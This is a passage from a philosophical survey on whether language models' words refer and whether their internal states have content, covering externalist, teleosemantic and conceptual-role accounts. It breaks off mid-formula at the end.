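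Koch's original paper rejected the idea that speakers must explicitly intend, every time they use a name, to use it as they first heard it. He thought it might be enough that they do not intend to use it differently. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that this leaves out the most plausible option, an intention that is real but usually implicit, like the ones that guide people when they walk or eat. He imagines someone who mentions Barack Obama several times and then says that she had no intention of referring to anyone. We would start to doubt that she had been talking about the former president, though she had no intention of using the name differently. The example may prove less than Green thinks, since a person who sincerely said that would seem to have been playing with the sound of the name, which is a departure from normal use. Koch, in *What does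 it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, gives a more precise condition. He says that when speakers add a name to their vocabulary, they must intend to use it as they heard it, but afterwards they need only avoid conflicting intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also want a condition that children can meet, since a child may speak well without having the concept of a convention. They therefore define the attitudes in terms of how a speaker's mind is organised. On their account, having an implicit belief about what a word means is having a concept that corresponds to the word, and having an implicit intention to communicate something is having a thought that explains one's words. Someone in Luke's position defers to the article because he acquired a concept of Peano by reading it, and that concept now explains when he says "Peano". If he named an aardvark "Peano", he would need a second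 concept.

This seems close to the continuity that Koch thinks Kripke's condition is meant to secure. The dispute is about whether only an attitude can secure it, and whether models have anything that qualifies.

### Whether a model could have a thin intention

Like Baggio and Murphy, Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model's tokens may be meaningless fragments. They add that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, so the vector can't determine which sense is meant.

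Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that this was true of older systems such as Word2vec. In a transformer, it is true only of the vector a token has when it enters the network, and the later, context-dependent vectors determine what the model prints. This part of the argument therefore fails for the models it is about, although one can still ask why any vector should stand for an animal.

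Some of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other reasons are not much better. They infer that a model cannot know that its vectors encode language, because transformers can also learn from images, brain scans or proteins. But nothing marks the nerve impulses in a human brain as language either. They also point out that chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can get inconsistent answers. Sita is free to choose her words too, but she chooses among ways of saying one thing. However, an engineer can set the "temperature" parameter, which controls the randomness, to zero. The model then always prints the most probable token, and it would be strange if that gave the words a meaning.

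Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main reason is that training aims only at prediction. They argue that any implicit beliefs models have must be about which tokens go together. They compare a model with a speaker, Sita, who is asked the way from Jackson Heights to NYU. She thinks of the neighbourhood and the university, remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street, and says so because she believes it. They say a model has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult.

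But we can't tell what a model has learned just from the task it was trained on. Grindrod argues that statistical analysis often works by finding hidden variables that explain the data, and that with text these could include features of what words mean. In word vectors from 2013, the direction and distance from "king" to "queen" are roughly the same as from "man" to "woman", though nobody had labelled the text for gender. This is evidence only about relations between words, and it falls well short of a memory of Jackson Heights.

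Their two premises are also in tension. To make the first plausible for children, Hattiangadi and Schoubye require very little of an intention, which makes intentions easier for a model to have. If some internal state of a model represents where the F train stops, and that state causes it to print the directions, the model seems to meet their definition. They can reply that the state only tracks tokens and does not represent trains, but then they need a theory of what gives a state its content, and evidence about the states in question. The philosopher Iwan Williams discusses whether models have internal representations that work like intentions on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, and treats the question as open. One could also conclude that models have intentions without examining their internal states, by adopting the interpretationism that Lederman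 and Mahowald discuss.

### Causal sources, logic gates and photocopiers

Some externalists want to explain reference without attitudes. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that if a famous boxer is the dominant source of a model's vector for "Muhammad", then on this theory a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. The dentist called Michael Jordan raises the same difficulty, which is serious if the theory ignores the prompt. Their better objection is that most effects do not represent their causes, so a causal theory needs a further condition.

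Internalists instead hold that a word's meaning depends on its role in reasoning, so a model could mean "and" by following the usual rules, which are to infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and to infer either one from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that models follow these rules, but reply that an AND gate in an electrical circuit has the same pattern. It outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the 1s and 0s may stand for nothing more than high and low voltage. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B are propositions, and they have already argued that a model's sentences do not express any. An internalist who thinks that the sentences do express propositions will not accept that step, so the reply succeeds only if the earlier argument does.

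Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a more interesting answer to Lederman and Mahowald's photocopier example. They agree that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful because it preserves what Rachel Carson meant. Lederman and Mahowald think that models are similarly sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model that learned from English* could have the same parameters as a model that learned from English and print the same strings, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to intelligibility.

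But English* changes only what the words mean, and its speakers find the text as intelligible as we find English. They could instead imagine meaningless text with the same statistics as English, and a model would presumably learn from it equally well. But a photocopier also copies meaningless pages as faithfully as *Silent Spring*, and they accept that its copies of the book have meaning.

### Meaning that comes with the language

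Several philosophers deny that meaningful output needs an intention in its producer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye count Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, among those who think that models' words have a derived meaning, as copies do. She is a surprising ally for externalists about models, because someone who takes speakers' thoughts seriously might be expected to say that models' words refer to nothing. Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, places her among the followers of Keith Donnellan, who reject Kripke's view that a use of a name refers by tracing back to the name's introduction. In an earlier draft, *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, Pepp (2016) separated the claim that a name refers to a thing because the speaker is thinking of it from the claim that thinking of a thing requires a way of identifying it.

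In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, a talk abstract, Pepp avoids this by distinguishing two sides of linguistic meaning. On the "subjectivist" side, meaning depends on users' beliefs and intentions. On the "consumerist" side, words get their meaning from the language itself, whatever their users believe or intend. In her view, human speech has both kinds of meaning, while a model's output has only the consumerist kind. She thinks that people who call LLM meaning an illusion have looked only at the subjectivist side. Her account partly accommodates these sceptics, since it explains why the model's "bat" and Sita's "bat" seem so different.

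Grindrod develops the consumerist idea. He thinks it is a mistake to start with theories of how mental states get content, because a model's output belongs to a language that already exists. Speakers' intentions may explain how a convention began, as Emma Borg has argued, without having to be present each time someone follows it. He then adapts two theories that could account for meaning without an intention behind each use.

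In his later work, Evans described a naming practice as a body of information that a community associates with a name. "Producers" can recognise the thing named and add information about it. "Consumers" rely on what others have passed on, as everyone alive does with "Aristotle", but they still use the name in the fullest sense. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers and never producers. He argues that they have stored the relevant information, because they answer questions flexibly and can often tell that the names in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" stand for a person, a place and an organisation. On his proposal, models do take part in the practice, but they depend on producers to maintain the connection between names and things.

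Evans still required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because several people can share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and points to Eliot Michaelson's suggestion that what happens after an utterance, such as how the conversation continues, can settle what a word referred to. If a model's answer mentions "Michael Jordan", the next paragraph might settle which person the name refers to.

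The other theory, Ruth Millikan's, explains meaning by function. Forms of words survive because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. Statements, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. A particular statement has this function because of the history of the forms it reproduces, regardless of its producer's state of mind. The usefulness of "Peano" plays no part in explaining the ants' trail, but it helps to explain a model's output because people's purposes shaped the patterns of use in the training text.

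Grindrod denies that this holds for a simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one, since he thinks its analysis of the text is too shallow. This distinction is difficult to defend. Such a program also prints "Peano" partly because people found the name useful, and it seems to differ from a large model only in degree. It would be better to say that the simple program's words refer even though its sentences usually mean nothing. Grindrod also admits that words like "that" are a problem. Theories that explain them without intentions often appeal to pointing, tone of voice or what is in view, and a text-only model has little or no access to these.

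### The designers' intentions

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Samuel Wheeler accepts that meaning depends on somebody's intentions but denies that they have to be the model's. He and his son, also called Samuel, share an email account that receives messages from their bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to one of them, though nobody at the bank was thinking of either. It can do so because one of them once filled in a form, and the bank and its customers share a standing purpose of using such names to pick out customers. Similarly, his thermostat displays a truth when it reads "The temperature is 70.3 F", because people designed it to do that. By contrast, he holds that an exact duplicate of ChatGPT that came together by accident would print no truths.

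Wheeler rejects Koch's idea that a model joins the chain of communication. He says a model treats the training text only as data about word sequences, as someone might count the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant. The comparison is poor because training, unlike counting, produces something that prints the words again in the ways people used them. Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's account of how it works. He knows this account is not introspection, and at best it restates public documentation.

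The designers' intentions could explain why a model's statements are supposed to be true. They explain less about why "Peano" refers to Peano, because the designers have never thought about most of the people a model names, and no form links each name to a person. Wheeler suggests that the model treats names rather like detailed descriptions. But if most of the training text credited Peano with Gödel's proof, the description might fit Gödel better, and the old problem with Luke's message would return. Wheeler accepts that the output has meaning only because people wrote the training text intentionally. If he also used that text's history to fix what names refer to, his view would be much closer to Koch's.

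### Speech acts without intentions

Green agrees with Koch that the words refer but wants to reach that conclusion without a theory of names. He uses J. L. Austin's distinction between three things a speaker can do. A phatic act is uttering words as words of a language, in keeping with its grammar. A locutionary act adds a grasp of what the words mean, and an illocutionary act, such as asserting or warning, commits the speaker to something. Green can perform a phatic act in Swahili by uttering "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means the dog barks, provided he is sensitive to which word is the noun and which is the verb. His "Mbwa" still refers to dogs, whereas dust that happens to settle in the shape of the sentence does not form words.

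Green argues that models have at least this much, because they have learned a great deal of grammar. He concludes that their words carry their usual meaning, even if the models intend and understand nothing. His account has the advantage of covering "and", "not" and "every", which Koch's account of names and kinds does not. Like Mandelkern and Linzen, he accepts that the reference of a shared name, such as "Aristotle", may sometimes be indeterminate in a model's output.

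Koch answers that phatic acts need intentions too. Austin wrote that the speaker utters words "as belonging to" a vocabulary, so a speaker who coughs and happens to make a noise like "go" has not performed a phatic act. In an example from Searle, an American soldier tries to convince his Italian captors that he is German by reciting a line of German poetry he doesn't understand. Koch holds that the soldier performs a phatic act only because he intends to produce a German sentence. If models have no intentions, they perform no phatic acts.

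This reply is awkward for Koch, who thinks training can replace the intention in Kripke's condition because it serves the same function. Austin's condition seems to require an intention in order to exclude accidents such as the cough, and a model's English sentences are not accidents. Koch would need to explain why training can replace one intention but not the other.

His second objection is stronger. Suppose that Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and uses it grammatically, and that, unknown to him, someone has that name. Koch has not referred to that person, so grammatical competence can't be what connects a name to its bearer. Green could also require the word to come from the language and not from the speaker's imagination. But for names, that requirement looks very much like a causal chain, which Green hoped to avoid.

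Green also objected to Koch's claim that models are built to apply words "in just the same way" as the training text. Green argued that people do not seem to learn words by building vectors, and that a text-only model cannot see a beach ball and call it red. Koch replies that he meant only that developers design models to continue human usage, by whatever mechanism. This reply seems right, because Kripke's theory never required people to be able to recognise what they name.

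### Words that refer and models that refer

The positions differ on whether the words in a model's output refer and on whether the model itself does any referring:

| Who | Do the words refer? | Does the model refer? | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No | No | Meaning needs intentions that models lack |
| Baggio and Murphy | No | No | Only people refer, though a model's output can be about things |
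| Ostertag | Doubtful | Doubtful | Causal history is not enough, and models may lack the intention to defer |
| Harnad | Only for readers | No | The model cannot pick out the things its words name |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Probably | Left open | The words have histories of use in a speech community |
| Koch | Yes, for names and many general terms | Left open | Training preserves the reference of words in the training text |
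| Green | Yes | Left open | Models use words in keeping with the grammar of a language |
| Pepp | Yes | Not as people do | The language supplies a meaning that does not depend on intentions |
| Grindrod | Yes | Yes, as a consumer of names | Models take part in an existing linguistic practice |
| Wheeler | Yes | Only derivatively | Designers intended the system to produce true answers |
| Cappelen and Dever | Yes | Yes | The dominant causal source of the information fixes what it denotes |
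| Lederman and Mahowald | Yes | Yes, if interpretationism is true | Copied words keep their reference, but invented names suggest that models have intentions |

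## Content from information and selection

A photocopier can print a meaningful page about Shakespeare even though none of its internal states are about him. A language model might be similar, so even a good argument that its words refer leaves open whether any of its internal states have content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that models have no intentions depends on whether those states have content.

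Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some of a model's internal states have content and that this makes the resulting sentences meaningful. They accept the surprising consequence that readers can misinterpret a model's output by taking it to mean something other than what the model represented. If the state behind a model's word "uranium" stood for plutonium, a reader who took the word in its ordinary sense would apparently be mistaken. Koch would presumably say that the reader was right and that the model had misused the word.

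### Why carrying information is not enough

Smoke carries information about fire, and the rings of a tree carry information about its age. Information theory makes this precise. The uncertainty about a variable X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), and the information that Y carries about X is the amount by which learning Y reduces that uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The formula does not require anyone to read or use Y, and it gives the same result in both directions. The presence of fire carries exactly as much information about the presence of smoke as the presence of smoke does about fire, but nobody thinks a fire represents smoke.

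A worse problem is that correlation cannot account for mistakes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains an argument for this by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Some brain state becomes active when a person sees a dog, but in poor light a horse can set it off too. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and gets the horse wrong. But the state correlates perfectly with dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and only imperfectly with dogs. If content were simply whatever a state correlates with best, the state would represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and would never be wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Correlation also gives no reason to say that the state represents the dog rather than the light reflected from it, or the pattern that light makes on the retina.

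Correlations are also easy to find in a large network. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible chance correlations between a model's activations and any property a researcher looks for increases with the model's size. Finding a state that correlates with uranium is therefore weak evidence that the model represents uranium.

### How selection makes error possible

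A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because animals have hearts thanks to the pumping, not the noise. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories, known as teleosemantics, in which the content of mental states depends on functions in this sense. A thing's function is usually what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for.

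In the standard example, cells in a frog's retina fire when a fly crosses its field of view, and its tongue strikes. The same cells fire at a BB pellet. Firing at flies helped frogs eat and have offspring, but firing at pellets did not. The firing therefore has the function of indicating prey, and it misrepresents a pellet as prey when a pellet causes it. The firing still correlates with flies-or-pellets, but that correlation no longer determines its content.

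Fred Dretske distinguished indicating something from having the job of indicating it. He thought an indicator could acquire the job while an animal is learning, if the animal comes to act on the indicator because of what it indicates. If the indicator later occurs without the thing it has the job of indicating, the animal is mistaken. Ruth Millikan, whose account of words Grindrod adapts, starts with the mechanisms that use an internal state. The state's content is the condition that normally had to hold for those mechanisms to succeed. The frog's tongue and stomach needed food, so on this approach the frog's state is about food. Someone who considers only what retinal cells can distinguish might prefer "small dark moving thing", in which case the frog is not mistaken when it responds to the pellet. A similar choice between possible contents arises for language models.

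Nicholas Shea does not require biological evolution. As Landau and Keren describe his theory, learning and design can also give states functions, provided that the states reliably contribute to successful behaviour. Teleosemantics would have little to offer on language models without some such extension. (*Teleosemantics & Swampman* traces a model's purposes back through its training algorithm and the people who designed it to evolution, but sees no need to make this ancestry part of the theory.)

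Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. This Swampman behaves just as the original would, but nothing has selected his states for anything. A strict version of teleosemantics therefore has the awkward consequence that he has no thoughts about the world. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no content at first, but adds that they can acquire it once he starts learning from feedback.

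Language models have a training history, so they are not in Swampman's position. But suppose a hard disk came to hold the parameters of a trained model by chance. Ordinary use does not change a model's parameters, so it isn't clear when Shea's remedy would take effect. The accidental model might answer questions about uranium for years without having any internal state that is about uranium. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to prefer a theory based on how a system is organised now.

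### Two conditions for a language model

In the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system's internal states achieve referential grounding when they meet two conditions:

1. They stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world.
2. They have a history of selection that has given them the function of carrying this information.

The first condition is easier to meet. People mined uranium, weighed it and measured its decay, and what they wrote depends on what they found. A model that learns from their writing has an indirect causal connection to uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also rely on indirect connections to quarks and ancient cities. They concede that a text-only model differs substantially from an animal because all its connections to the world pass through people.

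The second condition is that the states persisted because the information they carried was useful. Training changes one network a little at a time, keeping and strengthening whatever helps produce the favoured outputs, whereas natural selection operated among rival frogs. Even Cojocariu, who rejects the theory's application to language models, accepts that training is genuine selection despite this difference.

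Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is about fine-tuning. Developers want accurate answers, and accuracy depends on the world. If a state carries information about uranium, and this helps the model give accurate answers about uranium, fine-tuning will tend to preserve the state for that reason. The state then has the function of carrying information about uranium, and it misrepresents when it leads the model to give a false answer.

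They are more tentative about whether pre-training could be enough. Their best cases come from formally constrained domains such as board games, where a model may predict legal moves better by keeping track of the board. In the 2025 version of the paper, they suggested more generally that training text contains hidden tasks whose success conditions lie outside language. For example, a model can predict every answer on a new page of correctly worked sums only by getting the sums right. They also suggested that a prompt can set such a task, though it is less clear that anything is selected when the model's parameters stay the same.

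### What a state for "uranium" would be about

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a text-only model's vectors are ever about uranium. Answering that requires first deciding which state to examine. Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* (2026) that a network contains several kinds of representation and that we should distinguish what its weights store from the activations that pass through it. The number that a tokeniser assigns to "uranium" works only as a name, since a neighbouring number need not belong to a related word. A direction in the embedding space, which may be spread over many neurons, can also have content, as can the distances between vectors, which a transformer's attention mechanism can use. Mallory assumes from the start that networks come to represent their training data or more general features of it, so his account of these formats does not establish whether a given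 direction is about uranium or about the word.

Suppose activation along some direction is high in passages about uranium. It correlates with the word "uranium", with "U-235", and with the Spanish "uranio". It may also correlate with descriptions that never name the metal. Less directly, it correlates with what writers were thinking about, and so with the metal that led them to write. It does not correlate with the presence of uranium near the computer, so its content can't be "uranium here, now" the way the frog's state might mean "food there, now".

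Pre-training selects for the state because the state makes words such as "enrichment" and "reactor" more probable where people use them. Fine-tuning may also select for it because it helps the model answer questions about the metal.

The most obvious way for the state to misrepresent is to become active in a passage about the planet Uranus. That would seem to be an error about the passage rather than about uranium. The state seems to mean "this text is about uranium", and it could have that content even if everything the model wrote about uranium were false.

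To be wrong about the metal itself, the model must represent uranium as having some property. Uranium glows green in cartoons, but the real metal is silvery grey and does not glow. Suppose that a further state links uranium with a green glow and leads the model to state as fact that uranium glows green. That state misrepresents uranium if its function is to track what the metal is like, but it may be performing its function very well if that function is to track what people write about uranium.

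### Tracking the world or tracking what people say

The central difficulty for Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory is that it has to exclude that second description. Everything that enters or leaves a text-only model is text, and Williams (2025) also starts from this fact in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* applies the teleosemantic conditions and concludes, unlike Coelho Mollo and Millière, that a model's states do not represent the world after either pre-training or fine-tuning. After pre-training, they represent statistics about which words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in people's annotations of the model's answers.

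This seems largely right about pre-training, which reinforces false sentences as readily as true ones. By contrast, the frog needed actual food and gained nothing when its detector fired at pellets that only looked like food.

One can reply that the world best explains the text. Laboratory reports, safety manuals and news stories about accidents all depend on how uranium behaves, so a model that kept track of its behaviour could predict all of them better. It could also learn that cartoons follow other conventions. Pre-training would then favour states that track the metal, as long as what people write about it is mostly true. But if every chemist had made the same mistake, training would favour states that reproduce the mistake. A record of legal board-game moves can hardly misrepresent the position in this way, which may be why Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the argument to such domains.

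Fine-tuning is a more promising case. A handler training a dog to find truffles might give it a treat when it scratches at the right spot. If she digs each time and gives the treat only when there is a truffle, we would naturally say that the dog's reaction to a scent is about truffles. One might also say that the reaction tracks her approval, but her approval is only how the truffles influence the training. If she never digs and relies on her hunches about where truffles grow, the dog will learn to find places that look promising to her.

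People who rate a model's answers can be like either handler. Someone who checks an answer against measurements makes reward depend on the world, whereas someone who remembers the same cartoons as the writers may reward "green". There is often another link too, because developers may train a second model to predict people's ratings and then use its predictions as the reward. Each link allows approval to come apart from truth. (Whether feedback makes answers more accurate on the whole is a separate, empirical question.)

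A critic can add that when raters' beliefs differ from the facts, the reward depends on the beliefs, so a state that tracked beliefs perfectly would never do worse in training than one that tracked facts. This is true, but in teleosemantics content depends on why the actual state persisted, not on which hypothetical state would have scored highest. If raters rewarded an answer because they had looked up the evidence, the facts are part of that explanation. If they relied on memory, the explanation may include the facts or only their beliefs, and the theory doesn't clearly determine which. The state's content may then be indeterminate, as the frog's may be between food and small dark moving things.

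Learning through someone's approval also probably doesn't always produce states that are about approval. A pupil who learns about uranium from a teacher's marks has beliefs about uranium, not about the teacher's opinions. But the pupil could already think about metals, so the example doesn't show that marks alone could produce beliefs about uranium.

So the argument from fine-tuning seems to work where answers are checked against the facts, and to be inconclusive elsewhere. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent about the world without having states directed at it. For example, a model that tracked well-informed people's beliefs about uranium would usually give good answers.

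### Whether a model represents appropriate text

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also concludes that language models represent text, but by a different argument. He treats a language model as a model in the scientist's sense, which, like a city map, lets its users draw conclusions about something else. He favours the view that norms of appropriate use determine the target of such a model. A model's makers can set these norms, or they can grow out of established practice. Resemblance to the target is not necessary, since an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. Nor is the user's intention sufficient, because someone who uses that map to find their way around Brussels is misusing it.

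He concludes that a language model represents a class of "appropriate" texts that its makers have constructed. The makers remove duplicated paragraphs, insults and sexual vocabulary from the training text, and they judge quality partly by similarity to trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Fine-tuning then adds the style of a helpful assistant. When a model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", the output represents the English word, not a kind of astronomical object. A person who takes it as a statement about Venus is misusing the model, like the visitor to Brussels. People who talk to a chatbot are engaging in a fiction, though they can adopt its output and give it real effects.

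Like Baggio and Murphy, he objects that many tokens are only pieces of words and don't stand for anything in the world. But the word "uranium" names a metal even though its letters don't stand for parts of that metal.

If practice can establish what a model represents, as his appeal to norms suggests, it isn't obvious why using chatbots to find out about the world is still misuse. Millions of people do it, and the chatbots' makers encourage them. Factual accuracy is also one of the norms that developers train for. If a false statement about uranium is an inappropriate text, the class of appropriate texts depends partly on what uranium is like, and a model can't represent that class well without being sensitive to the facts or to somebody's judgement of them.

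Ruyant's conclusion conflicts with Coelho Mollo and Millière's less than it seems to, because he asks what the whole model represents for the people who use it, while they ask what some of its internal states represent regardless of users. Similarly, a barometer's needle can indicate pressure even if the barometer isn't a model of anything. Ruyant disagrees more directly with Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), who argue in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that language models are good scientific models of certain aspects of human language. He rejects natural language as the target because so much else has gone into the model. For instance, its answer to a question about the planets will also include the fact that astronomers excluded Pluto in 2006 and a mnemonic for the rest.

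### Causal ancestry and present contact

Cojocariu accepts that training involves real selection and asks what it selects for. The world selects frogs by whether they meet their own needs, and a frog that fails can die. Training selects a model through text, by whether it produces language that human raters find suitable. A rater may know a lot about uranium, but her knowledge reaches the model only as a score on a piece of text. The model's history is therefore connected to the world only through people. Cojocariu thinks teleosemanticists never had to consider this possibility because they developed their theory around frogs, bees and bacteria.

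Borrowing the standard doesn't seem fatal, since the truffle hunter's dog has no use for truffles and borrows its standard too. But the dog can smell truffles, and Cojocariu's other argument is about this kind of causal contact. The fly controls the firing of the frog's cells, so they stop firing when it leaves. He calls this causal coupling and contrasts it with causal ancestry, which is all that a model has. Encounters with fire are among the remote causes of a model's parameters, but no fire affects it now.

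Present coupling would exclude too much if it were a general requirement on content. Luke has a belief about Peano, who died in 1932 and has no present influence on anyone's retina. Cojocariu would answer that Luke began with direct encounters, as a child meets cats before learning the word "cat", and that language connects to patterns these encounters have already formed. This is close to Harnad's requirement that enough of a person's words be grounded directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions don't require this, and the frog example can't show that it is needed, because the frog has no indirect representations. The disagreement is about whether a system needs some states in direct contact with the world before it can have others that are not.

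Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. For them, "outside" soon comes to mean a lethal near-vacuum, and the meaning of "heavy" shifts because gravity is 0.38 times as strong as Earth's. The model's output still recommends stepping outside for fresh air, and will do so until the model is trained on new text from the settlers. Cojocariu infers that the model's states track text and are "connected to nothing underfoot."

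The story shows that the model is out of date, but not that its states lack content. If they are about Mars, the advice rests on a mistake, and making a mistake requires content. If they are about Earth, they may be accurate and the settlers are applying them in the wrong place, as they might with an old gardening book. He also compares the model to a photograph, which keeps the layout of a scene. He says no one would claim that the photograph refers to the cat in it, but most people would say that it is a photograph *of* that cat. His comparison with a computer-generated image of a cat is better, because there is no particular cat for that image to be of. This is a problem for the view that resemblance is enough for reference, but Coelho Mollo and Millière do not hold that view.

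### Cameras, robots and agents

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They are unnecessary if fine-tuning on text can satisfy both conditions. Images are not sufficient because a model that receives pixels may represent only patterns in pixels, just as a text-only model may represent only patterns in words. Nor is a body sufficient. If engineers attach a language model to a robot merely to turn spoken orders into low-level commands, the robot's movements are not part of the history that shaped the model's states. Cojocariu agrees that adding images would not provide the contact he is looking for, but his reason is that training on batches of data is nothing like a creature's successive encounters with things that matter to it.

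Coelho Mollo and Millière treat vision-language-action models, such as Gemini Robotics, differently. Some of these models' states persist through training because they help the system choose actions that bring about the right result. A state that guides a gripper to a cup is useful only if it correctly represents the cup's location, regardless of what people have written about cups. This looks much more like the frog, at least for cups. Such a robot would presumably still depend on text for nearly everything it represented about uranium.

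In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how what they describe differs from a PID controller, a device that can hold an oven at a set temperature. The controller's internal states are also selected for guiding successful behaviour, in this case by engineers. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that these states have very simple contents, because they do not claim that content brings understanding or a mind. Accepting this would make their conclusion about language models easier to believe but less exciting.

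They leave open whether the content in an agentic system belongs to the underlying model, a planning component, the temporary state of the whole system, or an extended loop of tool calls. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories. Suppose an agent looks up the price of uranium, saves it in a file and reads it back a month later, when the price has changed. The saved note is now wrong, but no training selected that note. Its content seems to come from the ordinary meaning of its words and figures, like that of a note on a refrigerator. The model's own states may have content for the reasons Coelho Mollo and Millière give, so describing a single mistake may require two theories.

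### Whether selection presupposes a user

Millikan's version of teleosemantics appeals to mechanisms that use a state. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that the theory therefore cannot explain how representation begins. Wu accepts selection itself as an ordinary physical process. But a state counts as a candidate for content only if something downstream already uses it to guide behaviour. If "use" means use as a representation, the theory assumes what it was supposed to explain. Wu finds the same difficulty in Dretske's learning period, because an animal can acquire the function of responding to an indicator only if it is already suitably organised.

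The charge depends on how much "use" involves. The frog's retinal cells trigger its tongue, which can be described as one event causing another, without mentioning content. Millikan's followers can say that representation consists in such causal use together with a history of success. For Wu, the system's operations must also be sensitive to what the state is about, and the system's own organisation, not just an observer, must register a failure as a failure. A frog that goes on snapping at pellets would apparently fail that test. The frog is not a counterexample, because Wu allows that states can count as representations in weaker senses, but it does suggest that the argument concerns a more demanding kind of representation than the one Coelho Mollo and Millière attribute to language models.

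Even so, Wu points out that they need to explain how a state is used as information. A vector learned from text is at least what Wu calls a statistical encoding, a compressed record of regularities in data. In a transformer, later layers use a state by performing arithmetic on it. To show that they use it as information about uranium, one has to find out what they do with it and whether doing that helped the model in training because of some fact about uranium, not just that the state is active in the right passages.

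### Contents unlike human concepts

The best description of the state might not mention uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière now take seriously the possibility that models have "alien" contents, which match human concepts badly or not at all. Models are trained to predict text one token at a time and to give responses that are rated harmless. The people who wrote the training text were not under these pressures, so a network might group things in ways that are useful for its tasks but not for anything people do.

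For example, a model trained to be careful about dangerous subjects could have a single state for uranium, the poison ricin and lock-picking. A researcher who tested it only on passages about metals would label the state "uranium", and the label would fit every case she had looked at. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for such networks should help predict the effects of intervening on a state. If she strengthened this state and the model became more guarded about ricin and lock-picking as well, she would have reason to change the label.

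## Content from relations among words or states

Coelho Mollo and Millière explain what a state is about by what causes it and why training kept it. Other theories start from how words or states relate to each other. This approach looks promising for a text-only model, because relations between words are what it learns best. These theories make two separate claims, and accepting one doesn't require accepting the other. The first is that much of a word's meaning lies in its connections to other words. The second is that internal states represent part of the world when their arrangement mirrors it and the system uses the match.

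### Postage stamps and conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend the claim about words, using the example of a postage stamp. Most people picture a typical paper stamp, but a country could make its stamps from clear glass, or larger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these cases, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the things it refers to can't determine its meaning. The cases share a role. Very roughly, someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter reaches its destination. The meaning of "stamp" therefore depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and when credit cards became a new form of payment, people could tell at once that a card would buy stamps.

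This pattern of inferences and associations is usually called conceptual role. Another example comes from physics, where the equation f = m · a relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people can't say what forces or masses ultimately are, but their thoughts about the equation still have meaning.

A model can learn conceptual roles from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with working out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements, which gravity produced. They also mention a mathematical result showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a record of just one dimension. They don't claim that the result applies directly to language, but it suggests that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover from text. On their view, one has to examine how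 a model's internal states relate to each other to find out what it means, because one can't infer this from its training objective. Hattiangadi and Schoubye skip this step when they argue from the fact that models are trained only to predict.

This is plausible for much of what people ordinarily call meaning. Someone who had only read about stamps would know what the word means well enough to run a post office. The stamp example is less effective against externalists, who never supposed that people have a mental list of stamps. Koch's paradigm terms, for instance, already apply to things that nobody has thought of. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are better examples, because they mean something without standing for any object.

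In their official conclusion, which is moderate, Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as "just one (optional) aspect of a word's full conceptual role" and accept that models lack other aspects too. But they also make the much stronger claim that having the right relationships between concepts allows one to determine what a word refers to.

### Whether a role needs roots in experience

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, deny that statistical relations amount to meaning at all. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them, to compare two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults texts and interprets them. On the model's route, the person writes a prompt, the model prints some tokens, and the person interprets those. The answer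 is sound if

P_AI ⊆ P_human

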